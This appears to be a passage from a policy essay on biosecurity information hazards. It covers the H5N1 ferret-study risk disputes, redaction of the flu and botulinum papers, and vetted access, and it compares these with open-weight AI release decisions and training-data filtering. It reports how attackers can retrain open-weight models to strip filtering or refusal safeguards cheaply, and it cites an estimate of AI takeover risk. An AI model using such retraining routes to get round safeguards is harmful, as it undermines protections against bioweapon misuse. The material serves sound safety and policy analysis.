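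Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), disputed nearly every step of Fouchier's estimate. They called the factor of 10 arbitrary. They said Fouchier had counted vaccines and drugs twice, because many of the workers in the accident records already had them. They also corrected his statistics. If nobody has seen an event in *n* years of observation, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, not 1/*n*. They also objected that Fouchier's *n* included years of work on bacteria. Based on clinical evidence, they thought vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker perhaps 5 to 8 times less infectious, not 100 times.

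Their best objection was that all these protections depend on somebody noticing the accident. In three recent incidents at the Centers for Disease Control, staff had sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory believing it was harmless, so the people who received it had no reason to take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine. If just one infection in 100 went unnoticed and spread as it would in the general population, the chance of onward spread would be about 200 times Fouchier's figure, even if he was right about the other 99.

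Fouchier was right that an average over many laboratories is a poor guide to one with unusually good equipment. The 2014 estimate could easily be ten or a hundred times too high for Rotterdam. But 70,000 person-years of records can't support his claim about billions of years. He multiplied the failure probabilities of separate protections as if the failures were independent, but a single careless mistake can defeat several protections at once.

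Multiplying averages can also understate the risk. In slides for an NSABB meeting in January 2016, a modeller warned that the average of a product is not the product of the averages, according to NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016). For example, if one laboratory has a 2 percent chance of an infection each year and a 50 percent chance that it spreads, and another has no accidents, so that both of its figures are zero, their average risk is 0.5 percent a year. Multiplying the average chance of infection (1 percent) by the average chance of spread (25 percent) gives only 0.25 percent.

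Fouchier first described his virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but later argued that it was probably less dangerous to people than to ferrets. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that if ferret results are a poor guide to human risk, they are also a poor guide for the public health laboratories that were supposed to use them. This objection is hard to answer, and it means that anyone who lowers their estimate of the risk for this reason must also lower their estimate of the benefit.

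### What $1.1 million could and couldn't buy

In March 2015 the NIH awarded Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland, a $1.1 million contract for an independent assessment, and by December the firm had produced 1,001 pages, as CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reported. For accidents, Gryphon modelled how containment might fail, whether the first infections would start a local outbreak, whether that outbreak would escape control, and how many people a pandemic would then kill.

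This gave useful answers about relative risk. Casagrande (2016), who led the study, works through some examples in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. If a recent seasonal flu strain is changed so that existing immunity no longer recognises it, an outbreak is 2 to 3 times more likely to escape control and could increase global deaths tenfold. Multiplying these makes the modified strain 20 to 30 times as risky as the original. A funder can use that estimate to demand better precautions.

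Gryphon could not rigorously estimate the absolute risk. Most laboratory accidents start with human error, such as a spill or a cut, and there was very little data on how often people in biology laboratories make mistakes. The team found figures on animal bites but had to borrow most of the rest from other industries. This uncertainty largely cancels out when comparing two viruses, because the same person could make the same mistake with either one.

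Others have still used the report for absolute figures. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* takes from it an estimate that accidents in US research of this kind have a 0.002 to 0.1 percent chance of causing a global pandemic each year. The paper doubles that to include deliberate misuse and multiplies by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016 to 0.8 percent a year. These figures are a reasonable rough guide, but they rest on the part of the analysis that Casagrande trusted least.

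Nobody had agreed on how much risk was acceptable, which was just as serious a problem. Casagrande asked whether a hundredfold increase from a low level was enough to refuse funding, and whether it mattered that someone down the hall was working on a more dangerous natural virus. His study could not settle either question. He had first compared everything with the 1918 flu virus, but by February 2016 he had switched to the 1957 virus, because exposure to the 2009 pandemic strain had left many people with some protection against the 1918 one. He thought any such comparison was arbitrary until somebody decided what the riskiest permissible research was.

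Gryphon's assessment was weakest on misuse of published information. It analysed thefts from laboratories and attacks on them, and calculated that if someone covertly infected a member of the public with a stolen virus once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would equal the risk from accidents. For publications, it used a cruder rule and counted a risk only if nobody had yet published a method for giving a virus the dangerous trait. Methods for flu were already in print, so Gryphon concluded that little information risk remained.

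Inglesby objected at the January meeting that new research could reveal easier methods. He was right, because a second method matters if many more people can follow it. He also complained that the report covered only five years of risks but set no time limit on benefits. A published method stays available, so its risks should be assessed without a time limit too.

In their 2014 article, Lipsitch and Inglesby left the risk of someone misusing published methods for experts to calculate later. Accident rates can be estimated from records of past accidents, but the risk of misuse may be impossible to calculate. In *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis for the NIH, the bioethicist Michael Selgelid notes that such risks are especially hard to estimate because nobody can predict what a malevolent person will do.

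At the same meeting, Fouchier described weighing risks against benefits as "impossible/subjective" in his slides. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018) were nearly as pessimistic in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, pointing out that nobody can measure the value of research when it is done and that estimates of its risk vary widely with the assumptions. NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a working group's draft, returned to judgement and proposed extra review for any experiment that could produce a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It also suggested collecting data on laboratory accidents, so that the next assessment would have better evidence than data on animal bites.

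### Marginal risk

Gryphon's rule about published methods is a crude test of marginal risk. For an AI model that might help with biological weapons, a fuller version would be:

extra deaths per year = attempts per year × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × deaths per successful attack

Tests of a model can help estimate the part in brackets, but not how many people will try, and they provide little information about how many would die. The part in brackets also depends on who is trying. A model may help a student but not a trained virologist, or the other way round. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) complains that developers often leave the attacker undefined. He wants them to specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and available time before they run any tests.

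The "chance without it" also needs a definition. A developer could compare its model with a web search, the best hosted models, or the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The same model may add a lot to what a search engine offers but nothing to what a competitor released last month. Comparing it with open-weight models already downloaded also hides the build-up of small steps that worried Bengio and colleagues. If five companies each add 0.02 percentage points to the yearly chance of a pandemic, together they add 0.1 points.

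The best-known official use of the idea was a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. President Biden had requested it in an executive order on AI. The NTIA assessed the risks and benefits that open weights add beyond those of hosted models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions in future. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

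That advice is out of date. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and his administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to release open weights but left the decision to them. The plan kept a role for the government in testing advanced models for national security risks. As Zhang describes, California and the European Union have required developers to document how they manage risk. None of these measures settles how much marginal risk is too much.

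### An estimate for open weights

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made one of the few attempts at a full calculation. He took models that could give amateurs significant help in making biological weapons, and compared releasing their weights with having companies only host them, behind good safeguards. He guessed that releasing the weights would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation.

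Most of this total comes from a small chance of a very large disaster. Covid-19 killed around 30 million people, and Greenblatt thought that the models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean only 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching his total would take an increase about three times larger or some considerably worse pandemics. He was open about the uncertainty, which comes mainly from not knowing how many minimally competent people would attempt an attack. An early, well-publicised incident might inspire imitators, but terrorists have so far shown little interest in maximising deaths, or they would already have used easier methods.

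He put the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year and doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights were that large. Even so, he concluded that releasing such models would probably do more good than harm. He thought there was roughly a 30 percent chance of a different and larger disaster, in which very powerful AI systems would eventually escape human control and take over. Open weights let outside researchers study how models work and make the public more aware of what models can do, and he expected these effects to reduce the danger enough to outweigh the deaths.

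Someone who puts the risk of a takeover at 1 percent could accept everything Greenblatt says about biological weapons and reach the opposite conclusion. Greenblatt said that the trade would probably not be worth making if he expected people to handle future risks well. He did not campaign for such releases, and he thought that still more capable models would be too dangerous to release. The benefit is also uncertain. One critic replied that safety researchers mostly worked with small open-weight models and had made little use of the largest ones. If so, companies could keep most of the benefit by publishing only the small models.

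### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI tried a narrower approach before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. A company that plans to publish a model's weights learns little from testing the model in its intended use, because users can change it. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might, making it as capable as they could in biology and in breaking into computer systems, then compared it with other models.

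The altered model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its threshold for high risk in both fields. It might let people do slightly more in biology than other open-weight models would, but it was not much more capable than they were. OpenAI cited these results in deciding to release the weights.

Zhang reports that on one test of practical biology laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss came within 1.2 percentage points of o3, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about equally well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of an expert's score. A comparison like this can support a claim that a release adds little to what is already available, without showing that what is already available is safe.

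The test is still an improvement on judging the model in its original state, and other developers should copy it. But OpenAI could only measure the worst its own staff managed in the time they had. People who download the weights can keep trying for years with better techniques. The test also did not estimate how many people would misuse the model or how much harm they would do.

### The value of waiting

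Suppose a company somehow had all the numbers and found that the expected benefit of a release exceeded the expected harm. It might still do better to wait. The figures in this example are illustrative, and their units don't matter.

If a company releases a hypothetical model now, the world gains a benefit of *B* = 100. Waiting a year reduces that benefit by *b* = 10. The model has a probability *p* = 0.02 of proving dangerous, in which case releasing it causes harm *H* = 1,000. The expected net benefit of releasing now is *B* − *pH* = 100 − 20 = 80.

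Now suppose the company will know for certain after a year whether the model is dangerous. If it is safe, the company releases it and the world gets 90. If it is dangerous, the company keeps the weights and the world gets nothing. Waiting is worth (1 − *p*)(*B* − *b*) = 0.98 × 90 = 88.2, so the company should wait, even though the expected value of releasing now is well above zero.

With these figures, immediate release has a positive expected value whenever *p* is below 10 percent, but waiting is better whenever *p* is above about 1.1 percent. A company that only checks whether the benefits exceed the risks will therefore release too early whenever *p* is between those two numbers. It also needs a fairly accurate estimate of *p*, which is hard to get when two estimates for the same kind of virus research can differ by a factor of 2 billion.

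Waiting is worth less if a rival might release an equivalent model anyway. Suppose another company does so at the end of the year, whether or not the model is dangerous. The world has then lost a year of benefits and still runs the full risk, so the outcome is worth *B* − *b* − *pH* = 70. If the probability of this is *q*, waiting is worth 88.2 − 18.2*q*, which exceeds the value of releasing now, 80, only while *q* is below about 0.45.

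Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones by well under a year on most measures, so for a leading model *q* could easily be higher than that. A shorter wait may still make sense. If the loss from delay is proportional to time, the loss over three months is 2.5, and waiting is better as long as *q* is below about 0.86. But three months would have to be long enough to find out whether the model is dangerous.

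The example also assumes that the company cares about benefits and harms to the whole world, not just its own profits, and that a dangerous model would do the same damage if released a year later. The most important assumption is that waiting reveals whether the model is dangerous. Suppose the company's tests catch a dangerous model with probability *r* and never flag a safe one. With no rival, waiting is worth 70 + 18.2*r*, so it beats immediate release only if *r* is above about 0.55. With a rival, waiting is better only if *r* × (1 − *q*) is above about 0.55. Tests that catch 80 percent of dangerous models would therefore justify a year's wait only if *q* were below about 0.31.

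Current tests may not be that good. According to Zhang, David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, after extensive testing, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help a moderately well-funded state weapons programme.

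If a company waits a year and learns nothing, *r* is zero and waiting is worth 70, compared with 80 for releasing now. The delay could still help if other people used it well, as Keim had hoped in 2011. If defenders could halve *H* during the year, waiting would also be worth 80, even with no new information about the model.

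## Removing the dangerous part: redaction and data filtering

Instead of delaying a whole release, it is possible to release most of it now and leave out only the dangerous part. The NSABB recommended this for the flu papers in 2011, and a medical journal did it two years later when it published the discovery of a botulinum toxin. An AI developer can't cut a passage out of a finished model, but it can choose what data to train the model on.

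### What the board wanted to cut

On 20 December 2011, the government announced the board's advice to publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. According to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the authors would also add text about the research's purpose, its possible public health benefits, and the steps they had taken to protect laboratory workers and the public.

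NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) explains that the cut covered the genetic results as well as the laboratory methods, because those results would let someone make the same viruses in another way. Readers would have learned that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but hardly anything about how.

Casadevall disliked censorship but accepted this proposal. Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research of Concern*, recall that the board saw no immediate public benefit from the genetic details as great as the danger of misuse. Redaction was also voluntary and left the conclusions in print, which made it easier to accept than the government censorship many biologists had expected after the anthrax letters if they did nothing themselves. Keim told *Nature*, in a January 2012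 report that Scientific American reprinted, that the board had reviewed only six papers since it began and had mostly "push[ed] back against harsher regulations".

Redaction quickly drew objections. Casadevall and his co-authors list three scientific ones: nobody can repeat a study without its details, readers can't judge a conclusion without the data behind it, and results that look useless today may matter later. Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, argued for openness in an article called "Science should be in the public domain". It was one of several opposing views that Casadevall and Shenk (2012) introduced in the journal *mBio*, where they also asked everyone for civility and kindness.

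For these two papers, the practical objections mattered more. *No attempt to steer biosecurity board's decision on bird flu studies* (660 CityNews, 2012) reported critics' argument that laboratories needed the full data to watch for changes in wild H5N1. The editors of *Science* and *Nature* would consider printing shortened papers only if the government found a way to get the missing details to the researchers who needed them. The papers' authors took part in the Geneva meeting where redaction was judged unworkable.

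Redaction also gave other governments a grievance. On 30 December, ten days after the announcement, the WHO warned that the new research could undermine the 2011 agreement on sharing flu viruses, according to a list of official statements compiled by the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council. The agreement depends on countries with outbreaks sending samples abroad. A health ministry has little reason to keep sending them if it may not read what foreign laboratories learn about such viruses.

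So the proposal depended on a system for sharing the details with approved people, and nobody had one. John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, had worked through a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would have to build one. He said he told the NSABB this, to no effect. Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, later explained the March 2012 reversal in *One Study, Two Paths* by saying that officials "found out they couldn't make redaction work", because there was no good international channel for the details and no agency was willing to run one.

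The timing was also bad. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, point out that a late attempt at secrecy can backfire, because everyone learns from the dispute which results the experts find most alarming. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference, and by January newspapers around the world were discussing it.

### Open or classified, with nothing between

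US policy made redaction harder still. In September 1985 President Reagan signed the directive NSDD-189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). Officials were trying to keep sensitive technology from adversaries, and the White House announcement acknowledged a widespread concern that these efforts could restrain ordinary science.

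The directive applies to federally funded "fundamental research", which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. The products of this research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's summary, *National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189)*, the government has to classify the work if national security requires control.

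Imperiale and Casadevall conclude that this left two options for the flu papers. The government could let the journals print them in full, or it could classify them, which was impractical because the researchers had done the work in unclassified laboratories. Neither option allowed the journals to publish the conclusions while access to the methods was restricted.

The directive does not stop an author from leaving something out, but officials in 2012 had no ready legal status for the omitted part, an unclassified document that only certain scientists, many of them foreign, would be allowed to read. The one exception was export control law, which made things worse. Casadevall and his co-authors report that the board heard in 2012 that export rules, among other factors, required publishing all of the methods and results or none.

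NSDD-189 is less clear-cut than people often suggest. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that the directive made classification only the "primary" means of control, and argued that a careful reading revealed a loophole. Lewis and colleagues write that agencies have also often used the label "sensitive but unclassified". Neither the loophole nor the label gave the health department anything it could use for two flu papers within a few weeks.

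### The toxin published without its sequence

Botulinum toxin, which certain bacteria produce, is the most poisonous substance known. Until 2013 scientists recognised seven types, labelled A to G, the last discovered in 1970. The US government kept a stock of antitoxins against them in case of an attack. Then Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health examined a sample from a baby with botulism and found a strain that made two toxins. The available antitoxins did not seem to stop one of them, which the team called type H.

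In October 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on the discovery without the toxin's genetic sequence. The journal normally requires authors to put such sequences in a public database, but the editors waived the rule because no antitoxin existed yet and a skilled person could use the sequence to make the toxin. They intended to keep the sequence confidential only until there was a treatment.

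Most of what is known about the decision to leave out the sequence comes from an investigation by NPR (2014). David Hooper, one of the editors, said the omission was Arnon's idea. Federal officials had supported publication and never advised him to withhold anything. The California department first told reporters that federal agencies had asked for the omission, and later admitted this was untrue.

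One of the journal's reviewers agreed that releasing the sequence immediately was too risky, but objected that the paper offered "little value for medicine, public health or biodefense efforts" without it. The reviewer thought the authors should wait a year or two, until there was a countermeasure, and then publish everything, which would have kept the paper complete but delayed its warning.

Biosecurity experts mostly approved of what the journal did. The *mBio* editorial on redaction was by Casadevall and five colleagues, including Relman, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, and Imperiale, who had favoured publishing it. They knew of no earlier case in the life sciences in which authors and editors had removed data for security reasons. They praised this one as responsible, partly because specific antitoxins seemed feasible in the near to medium term, which would make the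 secrecy temporary. They also asked who would count as a responsible scientist, how such a person would get the sequence, and when the secrecy would end, but nobody had answers.

By then Arnon had been turning away requests for two years. The Centers for Disease Control (CDC) first asked him for the strain in 2011. In May 2012 he met officials from the CDC, the NIH, the Defense Department and the FBI. According to Leonard Smith, who worked at the Army's infectious disease institute, every government official there wanted the strain. They needed it to find out whether the antitoxins in the national stockpile would work. That September Michael Kurilla, an NIH official, wrote to Arnon that he had exhausted his resources and would "simply declare defeat" if there was only more talk. The CDC received the strain in January 2014.

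Scientists outside the government couldn't get access either. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School asked for the sequence, and says that even part of it would have helped laboratories diagnose patients. He recalls that Arnon told him to search Google for Iran and botulinum toxin. Eric Johnson, who had studied the toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, complained to the journal that nobody could judge whether the toxin was new without access to the materials.

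Arnon does seem to have been sincerely worried. His team kept the sequence off its hard drives and deleted emails that might reveal it. He also warned the editors that anyone could request the sequence under California's public records law. NPR later used that law to get his emails.

The alarm was mistaken. In June 2015, researchers from the CDC and the University of Wisconsin reported that an existing antitoxin completely blocked the toxin in mice and cell cultures. The supposed type H was a hybrid of types A and F, and antitoxin against type A neutralised it. Susan Maslanka, who led the study, told CIDRAP that the California researchers had used an older military antitoxin that may have been weaker, though she called this a guess. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration had already published the sequence in December 2014 because they knew of the CDC's early results.

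Keim thought the journal's solution was effective because it spread the warning without the information an attacker would need. But he thought other laboratories should have received the strain sooner, perhaps even before the papers appeared, and that colleagues could have been given the sequence in confidence. Instead, they had to work out the sequence again themselves. Lewis and colleagues are more critical, and use the case as an example of how too much caution about information can hinder efforts to find out how dangerous something is.

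These judgements are compatible because Arnon withheld both the sequence and the strain. Leaving the sequence out of the papers worked, in that it stayed out of print for 14 months. Keeping the strain from the CDC caused most of the harm, and that began long before publication. The CDC took about 17 months from receiving the strain to publishing its findings. At that pace, if it had received the strain in 2011, it would have published by May 2013 at the latest, and the journal might never have printed the alarm.

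Still, withholding the sequence did harm, because it kept people like Johnson from checking the claim that justified the secrecy. The editors planned to release it once an antitoxin existed. One already did, but fewer people could find that out while the sequence was secret. Imperiale and Casadevall note that if the threat had been real, the secrecy would also have delayed work on a treatment.

This is a problem for the NSABB's criteria. In its November 2012 draft, the board listed four features that might justify restricting H5N1 research: the new strain could cause substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures were lacking, and misuse would take little further information or unusual skill. It suggested that a delay might be appropriate until countermeasures were widely available. Type H appeared to lack countermeasures, but only because a single laboratory said so. A board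 that used these criteria should have someone else check such a claim before acting on it, and should give that person whatever the check requires.

The case was also unusually well suited to redaction. The author wanted it, his laboratory controlled the strain, and no poultry farmers or foreign health ministries were waiting for the data. An author who opposes redaction can publish elsewhere. Imperiale and Casadevall mention preprint servers, where researchers post papers before review, and journals that will print almost anything for a fee.

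### Leaving subjects out of a model's education

Developers can't cut a subject out of a finished AI model the way an editor cuts a paragraph from a paper, because what the model has learned about a virus is spread over billions of numbers that it also uses for everything else. They can train the model to refuse certain questions or to act as if it had forgotten the answers, but these safeguards tend to be shallow. The closest thing to redaction is data filtering, which removes documents on a dangerous subject before the model learns from them.

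The most thorough public test on text models is *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), who work mainly at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and at AISI. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only the training data. Software searched every training document for terms from a list based on some 24,000 documents about risky biology. More than 90 percent of the training documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 percent of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 percent in a shorter final phase. A gentler version had a small AI model review the flagged documents in the final phase, and it removed about half of them, or 5 percent of all documents in that phase. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power that the training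 did.

To see what the models had failed to learn, the team used a public test of biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. One sample question is about airborne H5N1 in mammals, the subject of the ferret papers. The team first had to fix the test, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They showed no noticeable loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

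Filtering also withstood hostile retraining longer than earlier safeguards, which developers apply after training and which fail within several hundred steps. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million words and word fragments. Ordinary retraining on harmless text, such as a business might do to adapt a model, did not restore the knowledge either. The team also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores.

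This is a real improvement, but 300 million word fragments are only about 0.055 percent of the models' original training data. A later study, described below, put the computing cost of one such retraining attempt at roughly $50. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can retrain a model a little can easily retrain it more, but they expect good training material to be harder to get. The dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to build, and truly dangerous material should take more expertise to assemble, though nobody has measured how much more.

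Filtering also doesn't suit every danger. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review the experiments so far and find that filtering works best on whole fields of science. It works poorly on narrow scientific topics and on general tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A model can pick up a tendency from almost anything, whereas precise facts come from a small share of the documents. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering works for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. They also note that OpenAI's researchers found one form of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss.

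Mistakes in filtering are also harder to fix. A journal can restore a paragraph in an afternoon, but a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter removed too little or too much. Cautious filters also discard a lot of harmless biology, which most hurts biologists with good reasons to ask about it, and flu laboratories made the same complaint in 2012.

### Protein models, and the price of putting it back

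In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on a different kind of model in October. Protein language models learn from protein sequences instead of text, by filling in hidden parts. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a change will affect a protein. Their developers usually publish the weights, and the makers of two well-known biological models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, already leave large amounts of viral data out of the training data.

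The team trained models of several sizes with and without viral proteins. The filters ranged from removing only proteins from viruses that infect people (0.11 percent of the entries) to removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8 percent). In models with 35 million to 3 billion weights, filtering made the models worse at filling in viral proteins, and wider filters had more effect. Performance on other proteins was almost unchanged.

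Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster with size. When predicting the effects of changes to viral proteins, models trained without any viral data gained only 36 percent as much from growing larger as the unfiltered models did. On non-viral proteins, they gained 99 percent as much.

But the effect was very uneven. In one of the largest filtered models, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for more than three quarters of the decline in the ability to fill in viral proteins. For the family that includes influenza, predictions about the effects of mutations hardly got worse. This is probably because filtering can remove only what a model would otherwise have learned, and these models are fairly weak on viruses to begin with.

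Further training restored nearly all the lost ability. This took $47 to $79 of computing for the largest model and less for the smaller ones. These figures exclude the work of finding suitable data, but most of the relevant protein sequences are already public. The team trained each model only once, and it measured skill with viral proteins, which falls short of the ability to cause harm. Even so, spending $80 on computing is not a serious obstacle to anyone with the necessary expertise.

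Maiwald and colleagues found that the cost rose with model size and suggest that it could become substantial for much larger models. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, November 2026) gives a reason to doubt that suggestion. The study withheld particular skills from models of chess, molecules and ordinary text, then measured how much data the models needed to learn them later. The better a model had become at everything else, the less data it needed. One text model with 7 billion weights needed 15 percent of the usual training to learn the capitals of countries at one stage, and under 2 percent at a later stage.

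The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Maiwald and colleagues measured what it takes for a filtered model to catch up with an unfiltered model of the same size, which gets harder as models grow. Marosi and Antal measured what it takes to reach a fixed level of skill. The fixed level is more relevant because an attacker only needs enough skill to succeed, even if another model is better. By that measure, filtering gets weaker as models improve.

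In their chess experiment, they trained models on games in which nobody ever gave check, then showed them positions with a check. The models were worse than normally trained ones at telling which replies were legal. But when the models ranked the legal replies, the move the player had chosen came first in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for normally trained models. They had learned most of the skill from the rest of chess. Biology is less orderly than chess, so the results of experiments are harder to deduce from general principles. Still, a developer can't assume that a model lacks a skill just because the filter removed every example of it.

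Marosi and Antal also offer some evidence that filtering is harder to undo than removing a skill after training. Chess models that had never learned a skill needed 5 to 20 times as much data to acquire it as models that had learned it and then had it removed. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and suppressed medical knowledge while training a model on filtered text. At 1 billion weights, restoring the knowledge took more than 20 times as much data as it did after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the largest protein model, which nobody has tested, the cost of restoring the filtered knowledge would rise from about $80 to $1,600.

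Filtering is still the best safeguard of its kind. The Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) with more than 100 contributors, describes it as currently the hardest to remove after release. The Consensus also warns that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public.

### When the paper is already in print

The main limit of filtering is that a model can still use information it never learned if a user puts it in the prompt, which requires no retraining. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked the models each question twice, once alone and once with the abstract attached. Filtering had removed the knowledge the filtered models needed to answer from memory, but they did well when given the abstract. A safeguard added after training made them worse at using such passages,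 though none of the defences withstood every attack the team tried.

This matters for the flu papers because both were published in full in 2012. Filtering may keep their contents out of a model, but a user can still supply the papers, and so can any system that lets the model search the web.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that in such cases the model probably adds little, since the user could have found the paper without it. That is fair when the user only wants a fact. It is less convincing when a novice has the paper but can't follow it, because explaining difficult documents is one of the things language models do best. The experiment can't settle this, because the team deliberately wrote questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract. The results show that a filtered model can find a fact on a page, but not whether it could guide someone through a paper that assumes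 years of training. A model whose training data left out a whole field might do that badly, which would be a good reason to filter broadly, but this still needs to be tested.

For now, filtering is most useful against knowledge that is scattered, hard to find or unpublished. It gives much weaker protection against a result that anyone can download as a single document. A journal that publishes a dangerous method in full therefore limits what every later model developer can achieve by filtering.

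Redaction has a similar weakness, because a knowledgeable scientist may be able to fill the gaps, as some participants in Geneva had warned. As AI models improve, more people will be able to get that kind of help from them, so a redaction that would have stopped most readers in 2012 may stop fewer now.

Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also have to control who gets the models, or who gets the data needed to retrain them. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, the models generally did worse on those families and not on others, which gives some support for controlling data. Restrictions could therefore be narrow and leave most of virology unaffected. They would come too late for sequences that are already public, but they could still cover new ones.

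## Giving details or capabilities only to vetted people

The NSABB's advice in 2011 depended on vetted access, which means giving sensitive information or capabilities only to people whose identity and need someone has checked. The journals would print the conclusions, and approved scientists and health officials would get the rest. CIDRAP News reported that when the government announced the advice in December, it said it was working on a way to give the full details to scientists with a legitimate need. The government had not found a way to do this by the end of March 2012.

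### Why nobody could build the channel in 2012

Somebody had to decide who qualified. According to the NSABB's draft report of November 2012, the government wanted to admit people with suitable credentials and affiliations who were ready to use the findings. Those criteria are reasonable, but most of the work would have been in applying them. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, reports that H5N1 had infected people in at least 15 countries by February 2013. An official in Washington would have had to judge applications from laboratories and ministries in all those countries, and no agency wanted the job.

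Recipients also had to be able to keep the details secret. Francis Collins, the NIH's director, told the board in March that other countries' freedom-of-information laws were one of the obstacles, according to Scientific American. Under such laws, a state laboratory that received the full paper might have had to give it to anyone who asked. Stephen Arnon had the same worry about California's law when he withheld the botulinum sequence.

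US law provided no better basis. Export rules, the subject of the next section, pushed the board towards publishing everything or nothing, and classifying the papers would have shut out most of the foreign health officials for whom the channel was intended. Both papers had also already crossed a border, Fouchier's from the Netherlands to an American journal and Kawaoka's from the US to a British one. The Congressional Research Service later listed another option, in which the government would license researchers to do such experiments and see the results, but warned that this might reduce the amount and quality of the research.

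The WHO's 2011 agreement on sharing flu viruses needed the cooperation of countries such as Indonesia, and the promise of a channel also did little to win their officials' trust. An American committee would have decided whether an Indonesian scientist qualified for the details, under rules that nobody had written yet. Keim said of redaction, "The government hated it because they couldn't figure out how to do it."

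Some of this was avoidable. In 2007 the board had recommended that the government work out how to communicate sensitive research, including by restricted publication. Scientific American reports that little came of this because scientists resisted cumbersome new practices. Five years might have been enough to negotiate an arrangement with the WHO and the countries that had H5N1.

In March 2012, both sides of the board still agreed that a channel was needed. The majority voted to publish Fouchier's paper, but its NSABB findings also included a prediction that "in the very near future" there would be results that should go only to people with a legitimate need to know. The six who voted against publication also called the need for a channel critical. The board urged the government to build one quickly, but the government's November draft left the channel's design out of scope. When the botulinum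 papers appeared a year later, their editors had no channel to use.

### A private channel for one set of data

A company and a non-profit organisation have set up a channel of this kind for some AI research. In late 2023 researchers at Microsoft began studying a weakness in the software that DNA manufacturers use to spot dangerous orders. They found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that the software no longer recognised them. They worked in secret with manufacturers and biosecurity groups to repair the software, and published in *Science* in October 2025, after the repairs were in wide use.

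The paper is public, but some of its data and code are not. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the sensitive material in tiers ranging from low-risk summaries to the most critical software. Researchers who want access tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and approved researchers sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material.

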